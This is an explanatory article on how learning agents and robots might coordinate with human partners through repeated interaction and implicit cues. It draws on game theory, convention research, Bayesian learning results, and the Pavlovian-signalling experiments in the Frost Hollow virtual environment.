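# Can agents learn to coordinate with humans from repeated interaction without overt communication?

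## What counts as coordinating without overt communication?

Two parties coordinate without overt communication when they fit their actions together without telling each other what they are about to do. People often do this, and researchers in robotics, game theory and machine learning ask whether a machine can do it with a human partner and whether their coordination improves with repeated interaction.

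Carrying furniture is a common test case. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), 151 people recruited online worked with a robot named HERB to move a table out of a room, shown in video clips. They clicked a button to choose which way to turn the table, so that the robot faced either the door or back into the room. Facing the door was better because it gave the robot's forward-facing sensor a clear view of the exit. If the person and the robot turned in opposite directions, the table did not move. Participants were split across three versions of the robot. One version never spoke, and 60% of the people who worked with it switched to its direction.

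Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when each party's best choice depends on what the other does. In their simulations, Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the team 20 points for the door-facing way, 15 for the room-facing way and 0 for anything else. Simplified to one choice each, this is the following game, with the robot's payoff first in each cell.

| | Person turns robot towards door | Person turns robot towards room |
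|---|---|---|
| Robot turns towards door | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Robot turns towards room | 0, 0 | 15, 15 |

Both partners always get the same payoff, so this is a common-interest task. Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, because once both partners turn the same way, neither gains by switching alone. One equilibrium is worse than the other, and a pair can get stuck in it. The experimenters exploited this by telling participants that the table started out slightly turned, so that the worse direction looked closer.

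The shared payoff in the table is an idealisation because it leaves out any preference a person has for getting their own way. In pilot studies, several participants wanted to do the task their own way, and when the robot did not adapt, they lost trust in it and hesitated to work with it again.

In a mixed-motive game the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs:

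| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| First driver goes straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each prefers that the other swerve. A driver who announces "I'm going straight" wants to be believed, and the other may do well to pretend not to have heard. Two people carrying a table have no reason to mislead each other, so each can take "towards the door" at face value. Success in a common-interest task is therefore weak evidence that an agent can coordinate in a mixed-motive one.

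Interaction is repeated when the same parties face the same kind of choice more than once and can each use what happened before. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, model this as a game of T rounds with one payoff matrix for both players, in which the robot tries to maximise the total over all rounds. In their example, a person and a robot clear a table of bottles and bins. The robot cannot detect one of the bins and may push another off the table when it moves, which the person does not know at first. The robot may fail on purpose in an early round, because a person who has watched a bin fall will probably move the bins aside in later ones. In a one-off game, the failure would bring no later benefit. Repetition also lets a pair settle into a convention, a stable way of coordinating that works because each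 expects the other to follow it.

### Messages, cues and a vibration

The fallen bin carries information, yet few people would call it a message. Overt communication means sending messages, such as speech, text or agreed codes, that both parties recognise as messages and whose meaning is settled beforehand. An implicit cue is a feature of behaviour, such as a movement, a delay or a glance, that carries information though nobody sent it as a message. Three tests help to tell them apart:

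| | Is there a channel used only for messages? | Is the meaning settled beforehand? | Does the receiver recognise an intention to inform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head nod | Nearly | Yes, by custom | Yes |
| Exaggerated reach | No | No | Sometimes |
| Ordinary reach | No | No | No |
| Vibration whose meaning the person must discover | Yes | No | Usually |

Speech passes all three tests, but passing the second depends on common ground, the background knowledge that both sides presume they share. Dafoe and colleagues point out that signals mean nothing without it. Children spend years acquiring this knowledge, while scuba divers get by with a small set of hand signs, each with one precise meaning.

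*The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) describes two people who look at each other, nod, and pick up opposite ends of a large table. The nod counts as overt communication because it does not help lift the table and both people know what it means, even though people also move their heads to look around.

An ordinary reach is the opposite case, because a person reaching for one of two cups reveals which one they want without meaning to. A robot arm might instead swing wide to the left as it reaches for the left-hand cup, so that an onlooker can tell its target sooner. The roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa called this property legibility. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, count legible motion as implicit communication. The first two tests seem to support this, since the arm informs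 the onlooker while doing its job, and no code links a wide swing to the left-hand cup. The onlooker infers the target from how the motion differs from what they expected. The third test can go either way, because the designer did mean to inform and some onlookers will notice that.

Yang and Mavrogiannis built a carrying task around this idea, with no message channel at all. A person and a slow wheeled robot carried a light stick past an obstacle, and both had to pass it on the same side. The robot keeps a probability p that the pair will pass on the left. It starts from where the stick is relative to the obstacle and revises p by Bayes' rule from the velocities that both partners give the stick. It treats p as a stand-in for what the person believes, and computes the entropy of that belief, a measure of uncertainty:

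H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. The controller penalizes H, along with closeness to the obstacle and distance from the goal, so it favours movements that settle the side early.

Each of 24 participants did three trials with each of three versions of the robot. Pairs succeeded in 71 of 72 trials with the entropy cost, in 64 with the same controller without it, and in 37 with a planner that followed a learned model of human demonstrations. Pairs also swung wide of the obstacle earlier with the entropy cost. Several participants told the experimenters informally that they were unsure how to communicate with the robot, or whether it was ignoring them. They may have been talking about any of the versions, but it looks as if a cue can influence people who never recognise it as a message.

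Vibration signals are hard to classify, and much of the evidence from people working with prediction-learning agents depends on them. Pilarski and colleagues put a participant in a virtual-reality winter scene, where the participant slowly gains heat by standing on a small central spot and loses it to a recurring hazard. A second agent, the co-agent, learns to predict the hazard. Under a fixed rule called Pavlovian signalling, the participant's right-hand controller vibrates when the co-agent's prediction crosses a threshold. The left-hand controller vibrates for the hazard itself, so the right-hand one carries only the co-agent's signals.

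The vibration is a dedicated channel, but it has no agreed meaning. The prediction and the threshold fix what the signal stands for to the sender, while the receiver starts without any meaning for it and has to find one by noticing what follows the vibration. Experiments of this design test learning without a shared code but with a dedicated channel, so their results do not carry over to partners who have only each other's movements to go on.

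Even the code was only partly missing in this experiment. Covid restrictions ruled out outside participants, so the only participant was a member of the study team. Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), describing the same set-up in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, acknowledge that he had a deep understanding of the task. He knew what the vibration was for and only had to learn how early it came and how far to rely on it.

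### Agents that keep learning and agents that have stopped

The co-agent's predictions come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error. The terms are easiest to see in the table-carrying task. The state is the situation as the agent represents it, say the table's angle and the way each partner last turned. An action is one of the moves open to the agent, and the reward is the number it receives afterwards. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. The value of a state is the reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

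v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over what might happen, and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1.

Nikolaidis and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.9 for the table-carrying simulations and described the person by a number α, the chance that they switch to the robot's way after a disagreement. In a simplified version, the robot either gives way at once, for 15 points, or keeps turning towards the door until the person switches, for 20 points. The value V of holding out satisfies V = γ[20α + (1 − α)V], which gives V = 20γα / (1 − γ(1 − α)). With α at 0.5, V is about 16.4, so holding out is better. With α at 0.25, it is about 13.8, so the robot should give way. The two policies are equally good at α = 1/3. The better policy therefore depends on this person's α, which the robot in the silent version can learn about only by disagreeing with them and seeing what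 they do.

A learning agent needs partners to practise with, and the easiest to obtain is a copy of itself. Training an agent with copies of itself is called self-play. Two copies that both start by turning towards the room will coordinate well, but they will learn nothing about a person who heads for the door. Similarly, according to Dafoe and colleagues, self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at intersections.

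It also matters whether the agent keeps learning once it meets the person. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, trained a neural network on recordings of 31 human pairs carrying a 27 kg stretcher-like object and used the network to steer a robot. In a pilot study, six users from their research group carried a storage container with the robot in 108 trials. Compared with a controller that only yielded to the user's pushes, the network-based controller cut the mean physical work of the interaction by 59.2% and the mean completion time by 12.9%. The robot responds to its partner throughout, since the network takes in the object's recent motion and a force sensor lets the robot yield to a push. But the network stays fixed, so a user's eighteenth trial starts from the same model as the first.

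The table-carrying robot is in between, because its designers computed the policy in advance but the robot revises its estimate of α as it watches the person. The co-agent with the vibration goes furthest. It adjusts its weights, the numbers that produce its predictions, at every time step while the person is relying on those predictions. But the experimenters reset the weights to zero before each five-minute trial. In *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017) define communicative capital as the communication resources that a person and a machine build up through ongoing interaction. Because of the resets, only the person could keep any of it from one trial to the next.

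Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a review that tabulates 77 reports, note that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. Strictly, co-adaptation requires both partners to change, so a robot with a fixed network does not co-adapt, however much its users adjust to it.

### What an agent might learn

An agent that keeps learning could be learning about the environment, its partner, or what the task requires. Dafoe and colleagues make a similar distinction between understanding the world, another's behaviour, and another's preferences.

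In the vibration experiment, the agent learns to predict a hazard in the environment. The hazard's timing does not depend on what the participant does, and Brenneis and colleagues confirm that the agent's learning does not depend on his actions either. Even a co-agent that predicted the hazard perfectly would have learned nothing about him.

Learning about a partner covers their habits (what they usually do) and their intentions (what they are trying to do now). The number α describes a habit. The stick-carrying robot infers an intention, whether the person means to pass the obstacle on the left, and does so anew in each trial using a hand-written model. The network trained on 31 pairs has also learned habits, but these are the habits of people carrying things in general.

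None of the agents described so far had to learn what the task requires, meaning which outcomes count as success. Their designers gave them the goal position, the payoff matrix or the signal to predict. In the table-clearing game, the person, not the agent, had to learn the true payoffs.

The same behaviour can fit more than one of these. Suppose a person keeps turning the table towards the room. They may always carry tables that way, they may be heading for a second exit behind the robot, or they may know that the table only fits through the door at that angle. A robot that observes only the turning cannot tell which explanation is right, and each calls for a different response.

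## Can repeated play alone lead two learners to a convention?

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). On his account, a convention keeps going because people expect each other to follow it. Each person must also prefer to conform as long as the others do, and there must be an alternative that people would have followed if they had expected it of each other. Examples include driving on the left and a rule about who rings back when a telephone call breaks off. People don't need to agree to such a rule explicitly. Lewis thought the expectations could come from agreement, from precedent, or from one option standing out.

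In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied options that stand out. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place or time. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. His respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and their trains came in at Grand Central, so they had something in common to guide their choices. A person and a robot who meet for the first time may have much less in common, and then the only thing they are sure to share is the record of what each has done.

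### Matching without shared names

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, asked how two players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game when all they have to go on is the record of past play. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, go through the answers for small games. The players cannot talk, and they have no shared names for their options, so one player cannot aim for "left" and trust that the other means the same button by it. A player has no way to favour one option until earlier play has set it apart from the rest, and two players in the same position must follow the same rule.

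Suppose two players choose between two options, and each gets 1 point for a match and nothing for a mismatch. In the first round they can only pick at random, so they match half the time. After a mismatch, they match in the next round only if exactly one of them switches. If each switches with probability q, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2, where it equals one half. So they keep picking at random until they match, and then each repeats the choice that worked. The chance that they have not matched after k rounds is 1/2^k, or about 3% after five rounds, and the first match comes on average in round 2.

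A third option makes coordination easier. The players now match in the first round with probability only 1/3, but if they miss, there is exactly one button that neither picked. Both can identify it without having a name for it, and both pick it next. They therefore match by round 2 at the latest, and the average falls to 1⅔ rounds. According to Goyal and Janssen, no other rule open to such players does as well, so two players who each look for the best joint plan will arrive at the same one.

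Repeated play alone may not lead two learners to a convention when they have two options. Once they have matched, they would keep matching if both repeated their choices or if both swapped options every round. But if one repeats and the other swaps, they lose the match. With three options, a pair that matches in the first round can't rely on swapping, because a player who leaves the matching option has to guess between two others that play has not distinguished. Goyal and Janssen find that the two-option problem also occurs with four options and with six or more. With five, the best plan is unique only if the players care little about later rounds.

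Goyal and Janssen argue that repeating a choice that matched, which most people would call the obvious thing to do, is itself a convention that the players must have before they start. They draw on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argued that a past match gives one player a reason to repeat only if the other will repeat, and the other player's reason depends on the first in the same way. The underlying problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous, is that a finite record of examples fits any number of rules that differ on what comes next.

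This difficulty tends to matter more in practice when one partner is a machine that stores the task in its own terms than when both are people. Suppose a person and a robot have turned a table towards the door ten times in a row, and the robot has recorded each success as a clockwise turn. The next table starts out facing the other way, so it has to be turned counterclockwise to face the door. The person turns it that way while the robot turns it clockwise, even though both are following the precedent.

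### When both players predict well and still miss each other

A simpler learner counts the partner's past actions and responds to the counts, without modeling the partner's plans. The best-known version is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 and *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) describes step by step. A player starts with a weight for each of the partner's options and, after every round, adds 1 to the weight of the option the partner picked. The player uses each option's share of the total weight as the probability that the partner will pick it next. The player then takes the action with the highest expected payoff in the coming round, ignoring later rounds.

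Two such players may never match. Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, discuss an example that they credit to Fudenberg and Kreps, in which both players get 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The same thing can happen to two people turning a table who are equally happy with either direction. The first player begins with a weight of 1 on the partner turning towards the door and 1.4 on the partner turning towards the room. The second begins with a weight of 1.4 on the door and 1 on the room.

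| Round | First player's weights (door, room) | First player turns towards | Second player's weights (door, room) | Second player turns towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.4 | room | 1.4, 1 | door |
| 2 | 2, 1.4 | door | 1.4, 2 | room |
| 3 | 2, 2.4 | room | 2.4, 2 | door |
| 4 | 3, 2.4 | door | 2.4, 3 | room |

They go on like this forever while their estimates improve. After 100 rounds, the first player estimates a 49.8% chance that the second will turn towards the door, and the second has turned that way in exactly half of the rounds. But the pair has scored nothing, whereas two players tossing coins would have matched about 50 times.

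Each player has learned how often the partner turns towards the door but not that the partner alternates. Fudenberg and Kreps object to counting converging frequencies as success, because the choices themselves never settle down and the players' independent choices become correlated over time. They also call it "a fairly unsavory combination" that the players meet the same opponent repeatedly yet look only one round ahead. If only one player attended to order as well as frequency, that player could notice the alternation and fall into step with the other at once, but if both notice it in the same round, both adjust and they mismatch again.

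But Sela and Herreiner prove that two fictitious players end up escaping this deadlock in almost every two-option coordination game, and once they match they stay matched. The payoffs from the table-carrying study, 20 for the door and 15 for the room, help show why. With these payoffs, a player turns towards the door whenever they put the chance of the partner doing so above 3/7. Suppose the two have not yet matched, and let x be the share of rounds in which the first player has turned towards the door. The second player has then done so in the remaining share, 1 − x. Once the starting weights matter little, the second player turns towards the door when x is above 3/7, and the first does so when 1 − x is above 3/7, which means x is below 4/7. So if x is between 3/7 and 4/7, both turn towards the door and they match. If x is lower, only the first player turns towards the door, which raises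 x. If it is higher, only the second does, which lowers it. Each round moves x by less than the one before, so x eventually falls between 3/7 and 4/7. With equal payoffs, both limits are 1/2, so there is no range between them in which the players would match.

A tie can also end the mismatch, if a player whose two weights are equal picks at random. Sela and Herreiner claim that the mismatch can last only if some of the beliefs or payoffs are irrational numbers. That looks too strong, since the weights in the table above are rational and never tie.

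Players who forget earlier rounds can again fail to coordinate. Suppose each player remembers only the last three rounds, each prefers a different direction, and each values their own direction more than twice as highly as the other one. With certain starting beliefs, both hold out for three rounds, conclude that the other will never give way, and give way in the fourth. Each then remembers the other's concession and goes back to holding out. The cycle repeats every four rounds, and they never match. Sela and Herreiner show that players with any finite memory can fall into a similar cycle.

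### What a rational learner would have to believe

Fictitious players go wrong because each treats the partner as something that does not learn. A more careful player would hold beliefs about how the partner reacts to what has happened so far. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players do reach an equilibrium in the long run. Their premises are these:

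1. The game goes on forever, and both players see every move.
2. Each player knows their own payoffs.
3. Each starts with beliefs about the partner's whole strategy, meaning what the partner would do after every possible history.
4. Each revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the strategy that maximises their own discounted payoff in the light of them.
5. Whatever has a positive probability of happening, given the strategies that the two players really use, also has a positive probability in each player's beliefs.

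Both players therefore come to predict the rest of the game accurately. Since each also responds optimally to those predictions, their play comes to approximate a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Much of the later argument concerns the fifth premise, which game theorists call absolute continuity. A simpler and slightly stronger condition is the "grain of truth", under which each player gives some positive probability to the strategy their partner is using. Goyal and Janssen use a pair of examples to show how important this condition is, and we can adapt them to the table, with equal payoffs for the two directions. Suppose a person always turns towards the door. The robot believes that the person may do so for a while but will then switch to the room for good, and that the chance of one more turn towards the door is always 1/3. However often the robot sees the person turn towards the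 door, it expects them to turn towards the room next, so it turns that way and fails to coordinate with them.

Now suppose the robot initially assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the person will always turn towards the door. Each turn towards the door triples the odds of that hypothesis against the others. After four such turns, its probability is about 45% and the robot puts the chance of a fifth at 63%, so it joins the person from round 5 onwards.

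The robot's prior has to include what its partner will actually do, and Goyal and Janssen argue that rationality alone cannot ensure this. With two options and endless rounds, there are as many possible sequences of choices as there are real numbers, but a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Most priors will therefore leave out the partner's actual behavior. A prior that works already reflects some shared understanding of which behavior is usual. A designer who programs both players can build in that understanding, but with a human partner the designer has to guess, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did when they modeled people as having a fixed chance of switching after a disagreement.

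Goyal and Janssen's second objection is that the repeated game has many equilibria. Turning towards the door every time is one, and so is alternating in step. When the payoffs are equal, tossing a coin in every round forever is also an equilibrium, and players in it match only half the time even though their predictions are perfectly accurate.

Trying to rescue the fifth premise by telling players to keep an open mind can backfire, as Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are suitably diverse and each plays optimally given those beliefs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, retells a simple example of Nachbar's. Each player is sure that the other behaves like a weighted coin, with the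 same odds in every round, but does not know the odds. Such a player can learn any odds, but their best response is to watch which way the partner leans and follow, and a player who does this does not keep the same odds in every round. The pair in the table of mismatches is in this position, since fictitious play amounts to learning the odds of a coin.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises the result. He considers a set of strategies that the players regard as possible and sets three conditions. Each player must be able to learn to predict the play that any strategies in the set produce. The set must contain a strategy that is optimal given the player's beliefs. The set must also be broad and even-handed enough not to assume coordination from the start. For a large class of games, no beliefs meet all three conditions.

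Norman replies that the first condition is too strong because it covers paths of play that no sensible pair would follow. For example, one player might always turn towards the door while their partner always turns towards the room. If the player learned to predict this, they would want to change, so always turning towards the door is not optimal along that path. Nachbar calls such a partner an "evil twin". But the twin also scores zero forever, and nobody who was both learning and optimising would keep playing that way. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn the paths that optimal play would produce.

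The table-carrying game shows how much this changes. A hostile partner who mixed the two directions in the worst proportions could hold a player to 60/7, or about 8.6 points a round. Nachbar's theorem applies when that figure is higher than what a player can guarantee with one fixed action against the partner's most damaging reply. Here the guarantee is 0, so the theorem applies. Norman assumes instead that the partner replies in the partner's own interest, in which case a player who turns towards the door gets 20 points. His narrower impossibility result does not cover this game, but it does cover matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, provided that the players are not too patient.

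Norman also proves that learning can succeed. In one of his results, two players repeat a coordination game, each using a strategy that depends on no more than a fixed number of recent rounds, and each begins by treating all such strategies as equally likely. If that number is large enough, their play eventually comes close to an equilibrium. Both players must know the memory limit, so they start with something in common, much as Goyal and Janssen said they would have to. Getting close to an equilibrium could also take a long time. With two options each, there are four possible outcomes per round and 4⁵ = 1,024 possible records of the last five rounds, and the partner might behave differently after each record. By comparison, the users in Yang and Mavrogiannis's pilot study had 18 trials each.

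### What pairs of people manage

People can reach a convention in far fewer rounds, though not reliably. In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, pairs of people played very simple matching games twice, which is all the three-option rule needs. In the first round, the display gave them no common description of the options. Players showed evidence of optimal learning when the experiment limited both the mental demands on them and the information available to them. But some people did not use the optimal strategy even when there was only one, and irrelevant information and a more complex task both hindered optimal learning. A unique optimal strategy may therefore let two ideal reasoners coordinate, but it is a less reliable guide to what a real person will do.

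People who can send each other marks can work out a code as they go. In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, Galantucci (2005) had pairs play a video game from separate places. Each player steered a figure through a set of rooms, and the two had to bring their figures together, but each could see only the room their own figure was in. They could send each other pen strokes, but the pad distorted the strokes so that letters, numbers and ordinary drawings did not come through. Most pairs still built a working set of signs. Like the vibrating controller in the virtual-reality experiment, the pad had no other use, so the players knew from the start that whatever came through it was a message.

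Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) removed that help in *Signalling Signalhood and the Emergence of Communication*. In their embodied communication game, each player moved a figure around a box of four coloured squares. The players could see each other's movements but not the colours of each other's squares, and they succeeded if both finished on the same colour. Players could communicate only by moving, which they also had to do to reach a square. The partner therefore had to notice that a movement was a signal before working out what it meant, and several pairs never got that far.

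The pairs who succeeded often began by settling on one colour, say red, as the default. Once both expected red, a player who had no red square could move oddly, such as by shuttling back and forth, and the partner could work out that red was not available. This worked as a signal only because the partner expected the player to walk straight to red. With repetition, the odd movement came to stand for a particular second colour.

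## How does an agent turn its predictions into cues a person can use?

The players in the embodied communication game had to invent both the signal and its meaning. A designer can settle part of this in advance by building a machine whose signal always reflects the same learned prediction. The partner then has to learn how to respond to it. Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022) define this method in *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* and test it on pairs of learning programs and on a person. The vibrating controller in the virtual-reality winter scene, which they call the Frost Hollow, uses this method.

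Pavlovian signalling is named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned that a bell came before food and began to salivate at the bell. Their response stayed the same and only its timing changed. In the signalling, the fixed response is to send another agent a token, here a single bit, when the machine's prediction of an event crosses a threshold. The other agent can react to the token in any way or not at all.

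### Predicting something other than reward

A general value function (GVF) keeps the formula for the value of a state but replaces the reward with any signal the designer picks, such as a gust of wind or the current in a motor.

Three choices fix what a GVF predicts. The signal of interest, or cumulant, is the quantity to add up, written C. The discount γ sets the time scale, since a γ near 1 reaches far into the future and a γ of 0 ends the sum. The policy π is the way of behaving under which the prediction should hold. The sum from time step t onwards, called the return, is

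Gₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Cₜ₊₂ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂Cₜ₊₃ + …

Here Cₜ₊₁ is the signal one step from now and γₜ₊₁ is the discount at that step. The discount has a time index because it may change from step to step. The GVF is the average return for an agent that starts in state s and follows π:

v(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

A general value function (GVF) does not require rewards or actions. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) defines GVFs over any process that moves from state to state and uses them to predict how long equipment will run before it fails.

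Butcher and colleagues ask two questions about the wind in this form. In the accumulation question, C is 1 while the wind blows and 0 otherwise, and γ is always 0.9. A gust adds more to the answer the sooner it comes, so the answer rises as a gust approaches. In the countdown question, C is 1 at every step, and γ is 1 until the wind blows, when it drops to 0 and ends the sum. The answer is the number of steps left until the wind blows, so it falls as a gust approaches.

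If a gust lasts 2 steps in a 10-step cycle, then one step before it starts, the next two signals are 1 and the following eight are 0. This pattern repeats, with each repeat weighted 0.9¹⁰ times as much as the one before. The accumulation value is therefore 1.9/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 2.92, and each step earlier multiplies it by 0.9. Butcher and colleagues send a token of 1 when the accumulation value is above 2.05 or the countdown value is 3 or less. The figures below assume a perfect predictor and are calculated from the definitions, not taken from the paper.

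| Steps until the gust | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation value | 1.91 | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.63 | 2.92 |
| Accumulation token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Countdown value | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Countdown token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accumulation token gives four steps' notice and the countdown token gives three. In the machine version of the task, walking to shelter takes three steps, so the accumulation threshold leaves one spare step and the countdown threshold leaves none.

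### Telling the time from one bit

Perfect prediction requires the time since the last gust. The co-agent, the program that makes the predictions, observes only whether the wind is blowing, so its designers gave it a clock. They tried several clocks, and two matter most here.

The bit cascade is a row of bits with a single 1, which moves one place per step and returns to the start when the wind blows. The position of the 1 gives the number of steps since the last gust, so the co-agent can learn a separate prediction for each step.

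In the tile-coded trace, the 1 moves quickly at first and then slows down. Its place is the length of the row times (1 − e^(−at)), rounded down, where t is the number of steps since the last gust and a is a constant. If a is 0.3, one of the settings in the experiments, and the row has 15 places numbered from 0, the 1 reaches place 3 after one step and place 6 after two, but it is at place 13 after seven, eight and nine steps. The trace therefore tracks time least precisely when a gust is near.

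If a gust comes after nine steps, it raises the prediction for place 13. The next time, the 1 reaches that place after seven steps, so the co-agent already makes the full prediction at step seven. A bit cascade would also raise the prediction for step seven, but by less. With the coarse clock, the co-agent therefore tends to warn earlier but less exactly, because it cannot tell step seven from step nine.

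Coarse places also learn faster. The 1 stays on a coarse place for several steps, so that place gets several corrections in a row, while each place in the bit cascade holds the 1 for only one step. When a gust comes later than any before it, the 1 in the bit cascade also reaches places that have never been corrected, where the cascade still predicts nothing. In the virtual-reality version with regular gusts, Pilarski and colleagues found that the tile-coded trace gave reliably useful warnings after the second gust, and the bit cascade after about the sixth or seventh. The bit cascade's predictions were eventually more accurate, but the trial lasted only five minutes, so the early gusts made up a good part of it.

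### Learning from each step

The co-agent cannot wait to see the whole return before it learns, since the accumulation sum never ends. It uses temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by means of the next one. Let x be the list of features, meaning the clock's bits and one more bit for whether the wind is blowing. Each feature has a weight in the list w. The prediction is w·x, the sum of the weights of the features that are switched on. The version called TD(λ) repeats four operations at every step, with a prime marking values from the next step:

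1. e ← e + x
2. δ ← C′ + γ′(w·x′) − w·x
3. w ← w + αδe
4. e ← γ′λe

The trace e is a fading record of which features were on recently. The first operation adds the features that are on now to the trace. The second computes the error δ, which is the signal that just arrived, plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. The third changes the weights in proportion to the error and the trace, at a learning rate α. The fourth fades the trace. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches.

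Pilarski and colleagues studied these predictions with α set to 0.1, λ set to 0.9 and all weights starting at 0. When the first gust arrives, δ is 1, and the weights for the three steps before it go up by 0.1, 0.081 and about 0.066, counting back from the gust. After a single gust, the prediction therefore starts to rise several steps before the next one. The method also needs little memory and computation, since both grow only in proportion to the number of features.

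### Two programs in the Frost Hollow

In the machine version of the Frost Hollow, a second program, the agent, moves along a line of seven positions. It gains half a unit of heat for each step it spends in the middle position, and every 6 units turn into one point of reward. A gust removes all its heat unless it is at one of the two ends. The agent observes its position, its heat, whether the wind is blowing, and the token, and it has no memory beyond these. It learns by trial and error which moves lead to reward.

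Gusts lasted 2 steps. The still period between gusts lasted 8 steps in the fixed condition and varied from 5 to 10 steps in the random condition. In the drift condition, the still period grew or shrank by up to one step after each gust. Butcher and colleagues ran every pairing 30 times for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

Agents without a co-agent earned no reward in any condition, largely because they couldn't see whether they were leaving the middle or returning to it. An agent needs 12 steps in the middle to fill up, which is longer than any still period, so it has to carry some heat through a gust. Suppose it is one step from the middle with 3 units of heat and the wind is still. It should keep walking to shelter if it has just left the middle, but return to the middle if it is on its way back. It sees the same thing in both cases, so no fixed rule that picks a move from what it sees can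 work. The token distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 on the way out and 0 on the way back.

The agent's best response to the token depends on its heat, which the co-agent never sees. In the fixed condition, an agent that starts in the middle can gather 3 units of heat, leave three steps before the gust, wait it out, and return to the middle for six more steps. The token comes on again during those six steps, but the agent should ignore it this time, because it will complete its point just before the wind arrives and have no heat left to lose. This earns one point every two gusts, or 50 per episode, which matches the maximum that Butcher and colleagues report. If the agent leaves a step too early the first time, it reaches the second gust with 5.5 units, half a unit short. The accumulation token comes on four steps before the gust, so the agent has to learn to wait one step before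 leaving.

For comparison, the experimenters built an oracle co-agent, which had access to the time of the next gust and sent a 1 whenever the agent had to leave to reach shelter in time. The best learning pairs performed as well, or nearly as well, as agents working with the oracle.

Some useful tokens came from poor predictions. One co-agent had no clock, only an always-on weight and the bit for the wind. Its predictions moved the wrong way, with the accumulation value falling before a gust. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was still competitive with the others because its weight kept swinging across the threshold and the agent could learn to use the timing. At a rate of 0.01, the accumulation version earned about 30 points per episode in the fixed condition and less than 0.01 in the other two. Another co-agent had a clock that ran at a fixed period without restarting after each gust. It did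 as well as the bit cascade with regular gusts but was no use with irregular ones.

The choice of question also mattered more when the gusts were irregular. Pilarski and colleagues observed that co-agents with the faster learning rate failed to send some tokens, mostly with the countdown question. The question itself seems to be part of the cause. If every still period from 5 to 10 steps is equally likely, a perfect countdown gives the average wait until the next gust. After five still steps that average is 3.5, which is still too high to trigger the token, so a gust on the next step comes without warning. The token comes on after six still steps, which is also too late for still periods of 6 or 7, so it misses or comes too late for half of all gusts. By the same calculation, the token for the accumulation question comes on after four still steps, which is too late only for the shortest period.

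The two programs learned at very different speeds. In the fixed condition, the predictions settled within about 500 steps, or 50 gusts, and the accumulation token was already consistent after about 200 steps. The countdown co-agent warned all the time at first, because with weights of 0 it predicts that the gust is due now. It took about 100 steps to send its first 0.

The agents first earned reward after 200 to 600 episodes and needed roughly 600 to get close to their final level. Those 600 episodes contain 600,000 steps, over a thousand times as many as learning the predictions took. The designers treated one step as about half a second of human time, so a person learning at the agents' pace would need more than 80 hours. A person who already knows what a warning is should need far less time, but the machine results cannot show how much less.

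The token also did harm in one case. When 4 units of heat were enough for a point, an agent could gather that much in one still period by staying in the middle. Agents without a co-agent learned to do this in the fixed condition. Agents with the oracle did worse because they had to learn to ignore the token, even though it was perfectly accurate. A one-bit token doubles the number of situations this kind of agent has to learn about, even when the token doesn't help.

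### What the designer decides

Pavlovian signalling falls between hand-designed signals and signalling systems that both parties learn entirely from the rewards they get. A kitchen timer is a hand-designed signal because someone chooses when it will ring. It would work well in the fixed condition but badly in the drift condition.

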